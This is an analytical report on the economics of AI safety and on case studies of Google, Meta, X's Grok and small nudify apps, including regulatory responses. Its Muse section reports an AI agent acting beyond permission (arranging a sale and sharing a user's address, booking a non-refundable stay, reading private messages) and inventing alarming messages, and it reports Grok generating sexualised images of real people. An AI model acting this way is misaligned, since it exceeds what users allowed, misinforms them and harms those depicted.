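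The provider can underinvest for a different reason. Its safety work benefits every deployer, but it receives only part of that benefit through the fees it negotiates. If it captures half of the gain under a subscription, ρ is 0.5 and the deployers still add some data of their own, it collects about a quarter of the data that would maximise industry profit. The deployers would pay for more as a group, but each bargains alone. This matters most for a small app whose maker does no safety training and relies entirely on the provider's.

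Tsoy's main results assume identical deployers, so they don't directly compare large and small companies. In an appendix where deployers can differ, those with more sales invest more in safety because each improvement saves money on every unit sold. If β is 1, four times the sales justify twice the safety data. Large deployers therefore have a reason to be careful even if every firm can pay for its accidents.

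The model also covers only everyday errors that more data can reduce, not catastrophic risks, and no firm in it escapes its costs by going bankrupt. The absence of bankruptcy explains why splitting existing liability differently between provider and deployer changes the fees but not safety investment: a provider that bears more of the liability charges more to cover it. If some deployers can't pay, as in Shavell's model, moving liability to the provider could change safety investment.

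### How a less careful entrant can catch up

In Tsoy's model, deployers gain customers by being safer, but Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024) show in *Safety vs. Performance* how an entrant might gain them by being less safe. They assume that an incumbent suffers reputational damage at a lower level of harm than an entrant. Some regulation applies only to large companies, and the public is more likely to discover an incumbent's mistakes because so many people use its products.

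The incumbent and the entrant each train a simple statistical model on examples, and they label each example with either the most useful answer or the safest one. The incumbent has to use the safe answer more often to protect its reputation. When the two answers differ, this makes its product less useful, and more data doesn't fix the problem. The entrant can train almost entirely on useful answers, so its errors keep shrinking as it collects more data. With a finite amount of data, the entrant can overtake an incumbent that has an unlimited amount.

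The amount of data an entrant needs to compete depends on the incumbent's handicap, G, the performance the incumbent loses to safety. It is proportional to G^(−1/ν), where ν describes how fast errors fall with more data. Jagadeesan and colleagues take ν = 0.34 from earlier measurements on language models. At that value, halving the handicap means the entrant needs nearly eight times as much data. Research that makes models safer without making them less useful would therefore also protect incumbents from careless competitors.

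When an incumbent has limited data, the advantage appears in stages. While the incumbent's dataset is small, an entrant needs about as much data as the incumbent. As that dataset grows, the amount the entrant needs grows more slowly, increasing only about 5.6-fold for a tenfold increase in the incumbent's data. Eventually the amount the entrant needs stops growing.

Jagadeesan and colleagues warn that this can become a race to the bottom on safety, even though closer scrutiny of dominant companies makes the market more competitive. But they assume the difference in scrutiny instead of testing it. They also assume that users always pick the best-performing model, and they don't examine whether the entrant survives. A company that succeeds this way will face more scrutiny as it grows, so its advantage may be temporary.

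The two models reach different conclusions about competition because they rest on different assumptions about who bears the losses from an accident. In Tsoy's model, deployers bear the losses from their own errors, so safety helps them compete, whereas the entrant in Jagadeesan and colleagues' model mostly escapes the consequences and so gains by neglecting safety. Which model fits a real market depends on whether users, courts or distributors notice a small company's faults and penalize it for them.

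### The same fault in many products

Companies that share a model risk correlated failure, in which one fault affects them all. Suppose each model has a 5 per cent chance of having a certain dangerous fault. If 100 apps each use a separate model and the faults are independent, about five apps will have it. If all 100 use the same model, usually none will, but one time in 20 all of them will. The average number of faulty apps is five in both cases, but the shared model can cause a much larger disaster.

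Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sharing an algorithm can also lower the average quality of decisions. In their model, two firms hire from the same pool of applicants, and each can use either its own human evaluator or a shared algorithm that is somewhat more accurate. If both use the algorithm, they get the same ranking with the same mistakes, and the firm that chooses second takes the next name on the list. A separate evaluator would have assessed the remaining applicants independently. For some levels of accuracy, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two would hire better people overall if both used human evaluators.

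The model concerns hiring, but AI products have a similar problem. Each app maker may sensibly pick the safest AI model on the market, but if they all pick the same one, they may have no protection against its remaining faults.

Buying models from different providers protects against shared errors less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models choosing wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same provider made more similar errors, but so did larger and more accurate models from different providers. The study used test questions and a CV-screening task, so it doesn't measure how often dangerous faults coincide, but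 it suggests that a company using one model to check another may miss mistakes both models make.

The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 is an example of a correlated failure, though it did not involve generative AI. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its protection software. The computers crashed, and airlines, hospitals and banks around the world lost systems at the same time. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already hit 8.5 million machines. Although these were less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers, many belonged to organisations that run essential services.

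Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it, but did little for those that had already crashed. Staff often had to restart these in a special mode and delete a file by hand. Six days later, CrowdStrike's chief executive said more than 97 per cent of the affected software was running again. Measuring the harm by the rollback time of 78 minutes would therefore badly understate how long it lasted. AI that runs on a phone or in a toy could have the same problem.

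### How reach and speed combine

A simple formula brings these effects together:

exposure = users × rate of harm × days until withdrawal.

The rate of harm is the number of harmful events per user per day. The number of days is the time from launch until the fault stops affecting people, which in the CrowdStrike case is when someone has repaired the computer.

Suppose a fault harms one user in a million each day. A platform with 100 million users that withdraws its product after one day causes 100 harmful events. If 100 small apps with a million users each have the same fault, and each takes 30 days to withdraw its product, they reach the same number of people but cause 3,000 harmful events.

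The ranking reverses if the platform's fault goes undetected for too long. If the company takes 60 days to discover the fault and withdraws the product one day later, the total is 6,100, about twice that of the small apps. With equal numbers of users and equal rates of harm, the platform does better than the small apps only if it finds and fixes the fault within 30 days of launch.

The small apps' total also depends on how many of them share the fault. If three of the 100 have it, they cause 90 harmful events, fewer than the platform that acts within a day. If four have it, they cause 120. A market of small apps can therefore be safer than one platform if the apps have different faults, but it loses that advantage if they all rent the same model and inherit its fault.

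The rate of harm may also differ between small apps and the platform. In Shavell's example, the firm with assets of 4 was five times as likely to have an accident as the firm that could pay in full. If small apps harmed people at five times the platform's rate, the 100 apps would cause 15,000 harmful events in 30 days, and the platform's fault would have to last 150 days to cause as many. The formula assumes that the number of users and the rate of harm stay constant, and it counts every event equally, so it works better for wrong answers than for injuries that build up over months.

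### Predictions for the cases

The theory leads to several predictions that real cases can support or contradict:

- **Care:** Deployers that cannot pay for serious harm test less and release riskier products than those that can. Among companies that can all pay, being bigger should matter much less. A rich company that is careless where everyone can see the results would count against the theory.
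- **Movement of risk:** When large companies abandon a risky use of AI, small companies take it up, often with rented or open-weight models.
- **Discovery:** Large platforms withdraw faults quickly when users or journalists can see them. When only the company can see a fault, its size should not make withdrawal faster.
- **Shared suppliers:** Products from unrelated small companies fail in the same way when they use the same model, and a provider's correction or refusal to supply changes many of them at once.
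- **Liability:** Claimants pursue the model provider or distributor when the deployer has little money, and pressure on that larger company improves safety only if it can control what the deployer does.

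## Google and Meta: AI features added to existing apps and then withdrawn

In July 2026, Google and Meta each launched an AI feature and withdrew it within days. Both companies could pay for almost any harm, and both added the feature to a product that already had a huge audience. The theory therefore predicts that they would take care before launch and act quickly once outsiders could see a fault. They did act quickly in July, but when Meta launched an AI agent called Muse in September, it kept the agent running and expanded it while complaints accumulated.

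### Google Earth's image generator

Google Earth shows satellite and aerial pictures of almost any place. Journalists and researchers use it to check whether images of wars and disasters are genuine. On 30 July 2026 Google added a "create image" button, which used its Nano Banana 2 model to generate pictures based on the real satellite and aerial ones. Google suggested using it to visualise history or plan property developments.

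People who verify images objected at once. Henk van Ess, a digital investigations expert, wrote that day that Google had added "a button that makes things up" to the reference everyone else checks against. GeoConfirmed, a volunteer group that verifies images of conflicts, said people were already using the tool to invent military positions and relabel buildings as schools. The Straits Times' *‘Irresponsible’: Google rolls back new satellite image AI tool after backlash* (2026) reports that on 31 July, journalists at the news agency AFP used it to generate images of an explosion in Paris, a nuclear site in Iran and a bomb crater in Russia.

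Google first replied that the images carried an invisible watermark and that its policies prohibited misinformation, but it removed the button the same day, 31 July. Bonifacic (2026), in *Google rolls back the needless AI generation tools*, reported that the tool was available for less than a day. Google said it had seen people sharing screenshots that appeared to break its rules. It planned to strengthen the guardrails and bring the tool back, but Schenck (2026), in *Google Earth slams the brakes on Gemini image generation*, noted that the company had not explained what the new guardrails would block.

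### Instagram accounts as source material

Meta withdrew an AI feature three weeks earlier. It had launched Muse Image, an image model built into its Meta AI chatbot, on 7 July. One feature let people generate images using other people's public Instagram accounts, and Meta had turned it on for everyone by default.

The actor Hannah Einbinder pointed this out on Instagram and urged people to turn the setting off. On Thursday the actors' union SAG-AFTRA gave its members the same advice and said anything less than a clear opt-in was unacceptable. Meta withdrew the feature on Friday 10 July, saying it had "missed the mark" (Bueno Rebolledo and Dey, *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*, Reuters).

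Critics of Google Earth had shown what people could make with the tool. The problem with the Instagram feature was its default setting, which any user could find in the app, so its critics didn't have to show a harmful picture.

### Face recognition that Meta never switched on

Meta's smart glasses connect to a phone app called Meta AI. WIRED examined the app's code and found large parts of an unreleased face-recognition system that Meta called NameTag. The system would turn each face the glasses captured into a numerical signature and compare it with signatures stored on the phone. It would also crop and store the faces it failed to recognise. Much of the code had been in the app since January 2026, and the app was on more than 50 million phones.

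WIRED published its findings on a Thursday. Meta's head of communications, Andy Stone, replied that "the feature does not exist", and its chief technology officer called the reporting dishonest. The version of the app Meta released on Friday contained almost none of the code. Meta did not say whether it had planned the removal before the article appeared or still intended to build the feature.

Meta had never activated NameTag, so the code had not identified anyone, and users lost nothing when Meta removed it. The code had also been in the app since January, months before the removal. The one-day response is therefore weaker evidence of good practice than it looks.

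### Muse and the faults that did not end it

An AI agent carries out tasks, such as sending email or booking travel, instead of only answering questions. Meta launched one, called Muse, on 8 September and promoted it to the more than 3.6 billion people who use its other apps. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul 2026, Reuters, 18 November) reported that Muse had passed 10 million downloads. About a quarter of account holders returned each day.

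One of the first complaints came in late September, when a user named Matt Robb posted screenshots showing that Muse had agreed a price for something he was selling on Facebook Marketplace, given the buyer his address and arranged a pickup. He hadn't realised anyone was coming. Meta said it was investigating, and Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, wrote that Robb might already have given Muse the necessary permission. The same week, Meta made its safety warnings clearer after an outside researcher reported a security flaw, according to The News International's *Meta bolsters Muse safety warnings following security vulnerability disclosure* (2026).

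The security firm Claroc found another fault in Muse's links for sharing conversations. Each link contained the conversation's title and a random code too long to guess, but Muse put both in the hostname, the part of a web address that a browser looks up in the internet's directory. Some companies record these lookups and make them searchable. Claroc found more than 6,800 Muse links in one such collection, and anyone could open them without logging in.

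Claroc opened a few hundred of these pages. Most were unremarkable, but they included a loan application and a company's revenue review, according to TechSpot's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after sensitive documents turn up in shared chats* (2026). Claroc found no evidence that anyone had misused the links. It had told Meta on 8 October. Meta had shut off sharing by 20 October, according to Wilkins's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Caught Leaking Users' Intimate Personal Information* (2026), but the rest of Muse kept running.

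Paul's report drew on more than two dozen internal posts by Meta employees who used Muse, and it revealed faults that outsiders had been less able to see. Some employees had received messages about childcare requests they had not made or products they had not ordered. One was chatting with Muse about fishing weather when it added the balances of two bank accounts. He had never discussed banking with it and feared that the balances belonged to someone else. Another said Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission (Constantin, 2026, *‘An extreme privacy violation’: Meta staff flag Muse agent mishaps*).

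Muse was either mixing up accounts, which would be a serious leak, or inventing the messages. In early November, a member of the Muse team told colleagues that it seemed to be inventing them. Muse had built-in prompts to contact users between sessions, and it apparently made something up when it had nothing to report. Meta spokesperson Daniel Roberts told Reuters that many of the messages were hallucinations and that the company had already dealt with them.

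Reuters could not establish which explanation was right. Ma (2026), in *This seems like an extreme privacy violation*, wrote that the messages "were confirmed as hallucinations", but named nobody outside Meta who had confirmed it. We also can't calculate an error rate from two dozen posts without knowing how many employees used Muse and how often. Meta said employees use different versions from the public, so the rate among ordinary users could be higher or lower.

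One of the complaints came from an employee who said Muse had reminded her to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that competes with WhatsApp. Encryption protects a message on its way to the phone, but once the phone displays the text in a notification, any app with access to notifications can read it. Reuters reproduced the problem with help from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research group. Muse read Signal messages through notifications on an Android phone and through screenshots and accessibility tools on a Mac, but an iPhone blocked the same requests.

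A Meta employee said Muse had access to Android notifications by default. Meta replied that users have to grant that access. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone might approve notifications during setup without realising that this included the text of private messages.

Meta called the Reuters examples "isolated incidents" and said it continually improves its protections. Other companies made the most specific changes. Apple gave Mac users more control over agents' use of their data after a magazine columnist accused Muse of reading his private chats. On 20 November, Signal began blocking Apple's and Google's AI assistants from taking screenshots of messages, according to Starks's *Signal blocks Apple, Google AI screenshotting in response to ‘existential threat’* (2026). That may not stop Muse on Android, where it had read notifications rather than taking screenshots. On 24 November,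 six days after the Reuters report, Meta launched Muse in the UK and added it to Instagram's private messages, according to items listed beside MacRumors' older article, *Meta Pulls AI Image Feature From Instagram Days After Launch* (2026).

The table includes Apple's news summaries, which put false headlines beside the BBC's logo in December 2024.

| Feature | Launch | First complaint or disclosure | Outcome | Source |
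|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Earth image generator | 30 July 2026 | 30 July, Henk van Ess | Google withdrew it on 31 July and planned to bring it back | The Straits Times, Schenck |
| Instagram image references | 7 July 2026 | By 9 July, Hannah Einbinder and SAG-AFTRA | Meta withdrew them on 10 July | Bueno Rebolledo and Dey |
| Face-recognition code | In the app by January 2026, never active | WIRED's report on the code, months later | Meta removed nearly all of it the next day | WIRED |
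| Muse share links | Not stated | 8 October 2026, Claroc (privately to Meta) | Meta paused sharing by 20 October | TechSpot, Wilkins |
| Muse agent | 8 September 2026 | Late September, Matt Robb and a security researcher | Meta kept it running and expanded it on 24 November | Sood, Paul, MacRumors |
| Apple news summaries | By December 2024 | December 2024, the BBC | Apple announced a suspension by 16 January 2025, which required iOS 18.3 | Silicon UK, Willison, T3 |

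### Why some withdrawals were quick

Google may have acted faster than Apple because it controlled its software centrally. It could remove a button from its own service in a day, while Apple's suspension took effect only when people updated their phones. But the need for an update can't explain why Apple took about a month to announce the suspension, when its errors were at least as easy to see as Google's.

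Central control of its software also didn't make Meta act quickly in 2025, when its AI app's Discover feed showed users' conversations to the public. Anyone could see the problem by opening the feed. On 13 June, Malwarebytes' *Your Meta AI chats might be public, and it’s not a bug* (2025) warned that people were exposing medical and legal matters, often without realising it. Twenty days later, Mozilla's *Meta* (2025), a petition with more than 10,000 signatures, was still asking the company to fix the design.

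OpenAI had a similar problem that summer. Google's search engine had indexed more than 4,500 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. Users had chosen to share them, and a notice warned that they might appear in search results, but OpenAI still removed the feature shortly after the press noticed (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI is a new large AI developer, so established platforms are not the only companies that can withdraw a feature quickly. Central control doesn't guarantee speed either, since xAI was slower to stop its chatbot Grok from undressing people in photographs. None of these cases involves a small startup, so they can't show whether one would have acted faster or slower than Google.

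The second explanation, that companies act when outsiders can see and demonstrate a fault, fits the timing better. Google had a reason to act once people were sharing the fakes, and Meta removed the NameTag code only after WIRED found it. Meta's inaction over the Discover feed is evidence against this explanation too, but most of the quick withdrawals here followed a public demonstration or complaint.

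The two explanations can also conflict. WIRED could find NameTag because Meta had put the code on people's phones. If Meta had kept it on its own servers, reporters would have had no code to examine. Meta has more control over Muse because each agent runs on a simulated computer in Meta's cloud. The company can change all of them, which nobody can do for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines. But outsiders who see someone's bank balance in a Muse conversation can't inspect the records that would explain where the balance came from.

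The Signal messages don't fit either explanation well. Outsiders reproduced the problem, and Meta could have changed at least its own app, but it defended the access, saying users had agreed to it. In July, however, the company had accepted that the Instagram feature "missed the mark". Quick withdrawal may therefore also depend on whether the company admits a problem with its product.

How much a company loses by withdrawing a feature probably matters as well. The Google Earth button and the Instagram tool were only days old, so few people depended on them, and neither was essential to the company's main product. NameTag had no users. Muse is central to Meta's plan to earn billions of dollars from AI, which may be why Meta paused the sharing feature but not the agent. If so, the July withdrawals are a poor guide to how either company would respond to a fault in an AI product it relies on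 for revenue.

These cases may also make large companies look quicker to respond to problems than they usually are. The press is likely to report a feature that is withdrawn after a day, but it may never report a fault that stays in place for a year with little complaint.

### Why checks before launch missed foreseeable misuse

Google had ample warning that people might use its tool to make convincing fakes. In 2023, an AI image of an explosion at the Pentagon briefly unsettled financial markets. Early in the US war with Iran, an AI-altered satellite picture of a destroyed American base drew millions of views. AFP generated its false scenes in tests the day after launch, so a tester at Google could probably have found the problem beforehand. Google has not said whether anyone tried, and it may have tested for such images and considered its watermark and policy sufficient.

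Neither safeguard was well suited to this misuse. An invisible watermark helps only people who check an image with the right software, and a false picture of a bombing does its damage among people who don't check. Google also pointed out that generated images never appeared in Google Earth for other users. That kept one user's fake images off everyone else's map, but people were sharing them elsewhere as screenshots.

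The theory predicted that companies able to pay damages for serious harm would test more, and Google's failure here counts against a simple version of that prediction. But liability gave Google little reason to take care, because someone misled by a false satellite picture could hardly sue, and neither could a researcher who spent a day disproving it. Concern for its reputation seems to have influenced Google more after launch than before.

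Testing would not have fixed the Instagram feature, because Meta chose to turn it on by default. If Meta had asked each account holder first, it would presumably have had far fewer accounts to offer. Meta seems to have expected objections to NameTag. One internal memo reportedly proposed launching face recognition in a "dynamic political environment", when privacy campaigners would be busy with other things.

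Meta has described its checks on Muse in much more detail. In *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), a Meta vice-president says employees had been using the agent since early 2026 and admits that handing it their inboxes "didn't always work out as planned". Meta's own testers and outside researchers also attacked the agent before launch. It can't see users' real passwords, and a separate program called Sentinel stands between it and the outside world. Meta pays up to $300,000 for reports of security flaws, and Claroc reported the share links through this scheme.

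These defences mainly protect against attackers and agents that have already gone wrong. Many of the faults employees described did not require an attacker. Prompts meant to keep people engaged apparently produced alarming messages about money, and permissions from the initial setup let Muse read more than users expected. An agent can pass a security test and still do these things, because it is using access it legitimately has.

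Meta also had earlier warnings. One of its internal AI agents had posted inaccurate advice without the approval of the employee using the agent, and a colleague acted on it. For almost two hours, engineers could see sensitive company and user data they had no permission to view, according to Futurism. When Muse launched, employees were still reporting mixed results from their tests. A Meta official told Reuters that extra work had allowed the product to "hit the minimum bar we needed to" for release, as Paul reported at the time. Meta therefore released Muse knowing it would make mistakes, and judged its protections good enough.

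Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has cited those protections in rejecting calls for industry-wide safety standards. He argues that companies already have reason to build safe products because they want to earn customers' trust and avoid legal risk. But Muse's terms of service hold users responsible for what the agent does. If courts enforce those terms, a customer whose agent mistakenly books a non-refundable holiday may have to pay for it, and Meta will have less financial reason to prevent such mistakes.

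## Grok on X and the small apps that make undressed images

Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X had its chatbot, Grok, alter photographs of real women and children to make them appear partly or wholly undressed. Dozens of small apps in Apple's and Google's app stores could do much the same. This case, unlike the Google and Meta withdrawals, allows a comparison between a large platform and small companies whose products caused a similar harm.

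### A young company's model inside an old network

Grok comes from a startup but spreads through an incumbent platform. xAI, which trains the model, was founded in 2023, while X, formerly Twitter, had a mass audience long before generative AI. xAI could reach that audience because Elon Musk controls both companies. X has used Grok in several ways since 2024, including to generate text and images for users and to add context to their posts, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026).

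Grok's safety team was closer in size to a startup's than to an incumbent's. It had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents cited in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). By an outside estimate, Grok had 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year, or at least about 28 million per team member.

People can also use Grok through its own app, without going to X. The two services have different legal providers, which later limited what a British regulator could investigate.

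### Sixteen days to a technical fix

On 29 December 2025, X introduced a feature for altering photos of real people, The Independent reported. Users could reply to someone else's photo and tell Grok what to change, and Grok's account would post the result in the same public conversation, where the person in the photo and anyone else reading could see it. The publicity made the abuse easy for journalists and regulators to find, but was also a large part of the harm.

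X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January 2026, so fewer people could make the images, but subscribers still could. On 14 January, X added technical restrictions on edits that undressed people.

These restrictions left gaps. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* noted reports that the standalone Grok app was still making undressed images of real people after 14 January. Reuters also found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

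Google took a day to withdraw its satellite-image tool, and Meta took three to withdraw its Instagram feature. X took 11 days to impose its first restriction and 16 to impose a technical one, although Grok ran on the company's own servers and the images were publicly visible. Google and Meta withdrew their features completely, whereas X at first kept its feature for paying users.

### How many images Grok posted

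The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok posted about three million sexualised images on X in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the more than 4.6 million images Grok had posted publicly, and classified the sample with the help of AI (MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days*, 2026). It judged 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65 per cent, to be sexualised (The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*). Applying that percentage to all 4.6 million images gives the estimate of about three million.

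Because the sample is so large, the estimate of three million images has a sampling error of only about 30,000 either way. The estimate for children is less certain because it rests on roughly 100 images in the sample, and sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere between about 18,000 and 28,000. Classification errors could matter more, since someone has to decide what counts as sexualised and whether a person looks under 18.

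A separate count by The New York Times (2026) found that at least 41 percent of Grok's posts over nine days, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualised images of women. The Center's figure for women alone was almost two million over 11 days, so the two agree fairly well.

Both totals count sexualised images, not illegal ones. "Sexualised" is broader than nude, and some pictures may have shown consenting adults or invented people. Vergnolle goes further than the estimate allows by describing the 23,000 images as child sexual abuse material and treating the number as a minimum. But even if only a small fraction of the three million showed real people who had not consented, Grok would have produced tens of thousands of abusive images in under two weeks.

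The Center's count ends on 9 January, the day X limited the feature to subscribers, so it does not measure how much the restrictions reduced the abuse.

### Dozens of apps in two stores

The controversy led the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, to check whether other apps could do the same thing. *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, published on 27 January 2026, identified 55 such apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store. With 38 in both, the total was 64.

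The group searched the app stores for words like "nudify" and also tried apps from a list that the broadcaster CNBC had shared. It uploaded AI-generated pictures of clothed women, so no real person was involved. Some apps undressed the woman on request, while others put her face on a naked body. The audit counted images of women in bikinis or other minimal clothing as well as nude images. When an app had no free features, the group sometimes judged it by its advertised templates.

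The 64 apps had a combined 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue, according to the analytics firm AppMagic. These figures cover each app's whole lifetime and all its uses. Many of the apps also make headshots, cartoons or joke face swaps, and the 705 million includes anyone who downloaded one only for those purposes. The download total therefore measures how many people could easily have made an undressed image, but it doesn't show how many did.

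The audit gives details of several makers:

| Maker | Downloads of the app | Lifetime revenue | Response to the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Port, California | Over 10 million | $1 million | None |
| Collart, Singapore | Over 7 million | Over $2 million | Said it had invested in preventing misuse |
| Bizo Mobile, Poland | Over 10 million | Over $100,000 | Updated its Android app by 23 January, but needed longer for iPhones |
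| Dirgasena, apparently Indonesia | Over 5.5 million | Not stated | None |
| Swapify, San Francisco | Over 500,000 | Over $100,000 | Began an internal review |
| An individual in Henan, China | Over 500,000 | $50,000 | None |

Those six apps account for only about 5 per cent of the 705 million downloads, but their revenues fit the theory of the judgment-proof firm. A victim who traced a picture to the developer in Henan would have to sue abroad, and the app's entire income might not cover the legal costs.

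Some makers could have prevented the images. Bizo Mobile's app detected adult content in its own output and blurred the picture, but then prompted the user to tap to see it. The Henan developer's iPhone app blocked a request that its Android version had accepted, but then accepted one to show the same woman in a bikini.

Apple and Google already banned such apps from their stores, and both had reviewed these apps before listing them. One had been in Apple's store since February 2025, about 11 months before the audit. When the Tech Transparency Project supplied its list, Apple said it had removed 28 apps, though the group counted 27. Google removed 31. By the group's count, that left 20 apps in Apple's store and 24 in Google's.

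Apple and Google kept X and Grok in their stores, although three US senators had asked them to remove both. When the group searched Apple's store for "nudify", Grok was the first result below an advertisement for Collart. By then X had promised to stop the abuse, which gave the stores a reason to wait, but some of the small makers also promised changes. Removing X, unlike removing a small face-swapping app, would have cut off a social network that people mostly use for other things.

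### What the EU requires of very large platforms

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, puts its heaviest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X. *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) explains that Articles 34 and 35 require X to assess and reduce the systemic risks of its service. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to women and children. X must also make a separate assessment before adding a function likely to have a critical effect on its risks.

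Before releasing Grok, X should therefore have considered what people might do with it. A five-person company whose app does the same thing has no such duty under the Act. In theory, spreading AI through a large platform adds a safety check before launch.

X assessed its own risks. According to Vergnolle, it never mentioned Grok as a possible risk in its three annual reports. In one, it called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as low risk. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or closely enough related that the reports should have covered it.

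The European Commission opened a formal case on 26 January 2026 to examine whether X properly assessed Grok's risks and submitted the required report before adding Grok's functions (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The case was still undecided on 3 December.

Ten months is not unusually slow for this law. The same week, the Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements, in a case it had opened in April 2024. Meta can still reply, but if the Commission makes a final decision against it, the Commission could fine it up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026)).

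X's size and connections also help it resist regulators. The Commission fined it €120 million in late 2025, after a two-year investigation into other matters, including the blue ticks on its accounts. X is challenging the fine in court, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support the challenge (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The developer in Henan is unlikely to receive such help.

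### Ofcom's investigation

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, acted faster at first. It contacted X on 5 January, a week after the feature appeared, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Digital Policy Alert records that on 17 February Ofcom announced an audit of X and Grok for that month and March, in which its researchers would use accounts and devices that Ofcom managed. If the audit went ahead, Ofcom inspected the product independently as well as having power over the company.

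Britain's Online Safety Act covers only part of what Grok does, because it applies to content that users share with each other or find through search. In an update on 3 February, Ofcom (2026) said it could not investigate illegal images that people made with the standalone Grok service. Ofcom can examine how X handled the risk when someone makes a picture through Grok on X, but it has much less power over the company when the same model makes the same picture in a private chat in the Grok app. However, under a new law, it has been a crime since 6 February for a person to create or request such an image.

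On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed its investigation to X's handling of illegal content and complaints about it. It set aside its questions about X's duties to children without reaching any findings. It had discovered that some accounts could see pornography without proving their age, but this was not directly connected to the reports about Grok, and X had corrected it. According to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom was still gathering evidence and had not issued a provisional notice, which comes before a final decision. It hoped to publish another update before the end of the year.

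If X broke the law, Ofcom can fine it up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the worst cases, Ofcom can also ask a court to block the site, but it has said it is unlikely to do this often because of the effect on freedom of expression. As with the app stores, X's many legitimate users make the strongest penalty harder to use. Indonesia was less cautious and blocked Grok over the images.

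### The ban on undressing tools

The EU has now banned the tools themselves. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation (2025/0359)* records that an amendment to the EU's AI Act came into force on 27 July 2026 with a grace period. The ban took effect on 2 December. It covers tools that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic images, video or audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent.

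The EU's rule is conditional, although one of the Members of the European Parliament responsible for the law called it "an outright ban on AI nudification apps" (European Parliament, *AI Act*). According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), a company breaks the rule by offering a system whose purpose is to make undressed images. It also breaks the rule if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from its system without much technical work and the company has not installed adequate safeguards. The second condition matters most for Grok and general photo editors, because their makers can say they built them for something else.

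The rule's wording may still not cover some of the images made on X. A picture that puts a clothed woman in a bikini is sexualised by the Center's standard, but may not show her intimate parts. The Commission is taking comments until 8 January 2027 on draft guidelines that could decide how the rule applies to such images.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, except that small companies and startups face the lower of the two. If the Henan developer had earned all $50,000 from its app in one year and had no other income, its maximum fine would be $3,500. The lower limit prevents a mistake from bankrupting a small business, but a maker of undressing apps could treat it as a modest cost.

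The EU ban had little visible effect on its first day. Mantzarlis (2026) and the researcher Benjamin Shultz checked the ten most popular undressing websites for *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* and found nine still available in at least two EU countries. When the researchers uploaded an AI-generated picture of a woman, eight of the ten removed some of her clothes and six undressed her completely without payment (Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026)). The only safeguard was a box that users ticked to say they had consent.

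One site, which operated under Estonian law, had apparently closed. The operators of the others had known about the ban for at least four months. Enforcement falls to national authorities and the EU's AI Office. Ireland's authority was only five months old, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), and the Austrian Green party, Grüne (2026), complained that Austria had not named one. A single day is too short to judge the ban, but these offices will probably take much longer to find the owners of foreign websites than to find X.

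### One platform to pursue or dozens of makers

X was much easier to study than the apps. Researchers could sample Grok's public posts and estimate how many sexualised images there were. Nobody can do this for the 64 apps, because their pictures usually go straight to the user's phone, and a woman whose colleague makes one of her may never find out. The Tech Transparency Project had to test the apps one at a time, which showed what each could do but not how often people did it.

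It is hard to say whether Grok on X or the small apps do more harm. The New York Times reported that Grok's output in a few days exceeded the collections of sexualised deepfakes on other websites. But Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) say in *Targeted and Ignored* that most of the harm is on small sites, often abroad, while the EU's strictest duties apply to the largest platforms. They searched 200 websites for all 720 Members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them to deepfake pornography, including about one in six of the women, though only eight members had manipulated images of themselves online at the time. The search covered only sites already known for such material, so it would not have counted pictures on X.

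The ten undressing websites had 38 million visits in October, or about 1.2 million a day. Grok posted about 270,000 sexualised images a day during the period the Center studied. Nobody outside the websites knows what share of visits produce an image, but if more than about one in five do, the websites make more images every day than Grok did during that period.

The comparison of speed depends on the starting point. X's 16 days from launch were far shorter than the 11 months that one app spent in Apple's store. But the response to the small apps was faster when measured from the first public report. Apple and Google removed about half of them around the time the audit appeared, and Bizo Mobile updated its Android app before then.

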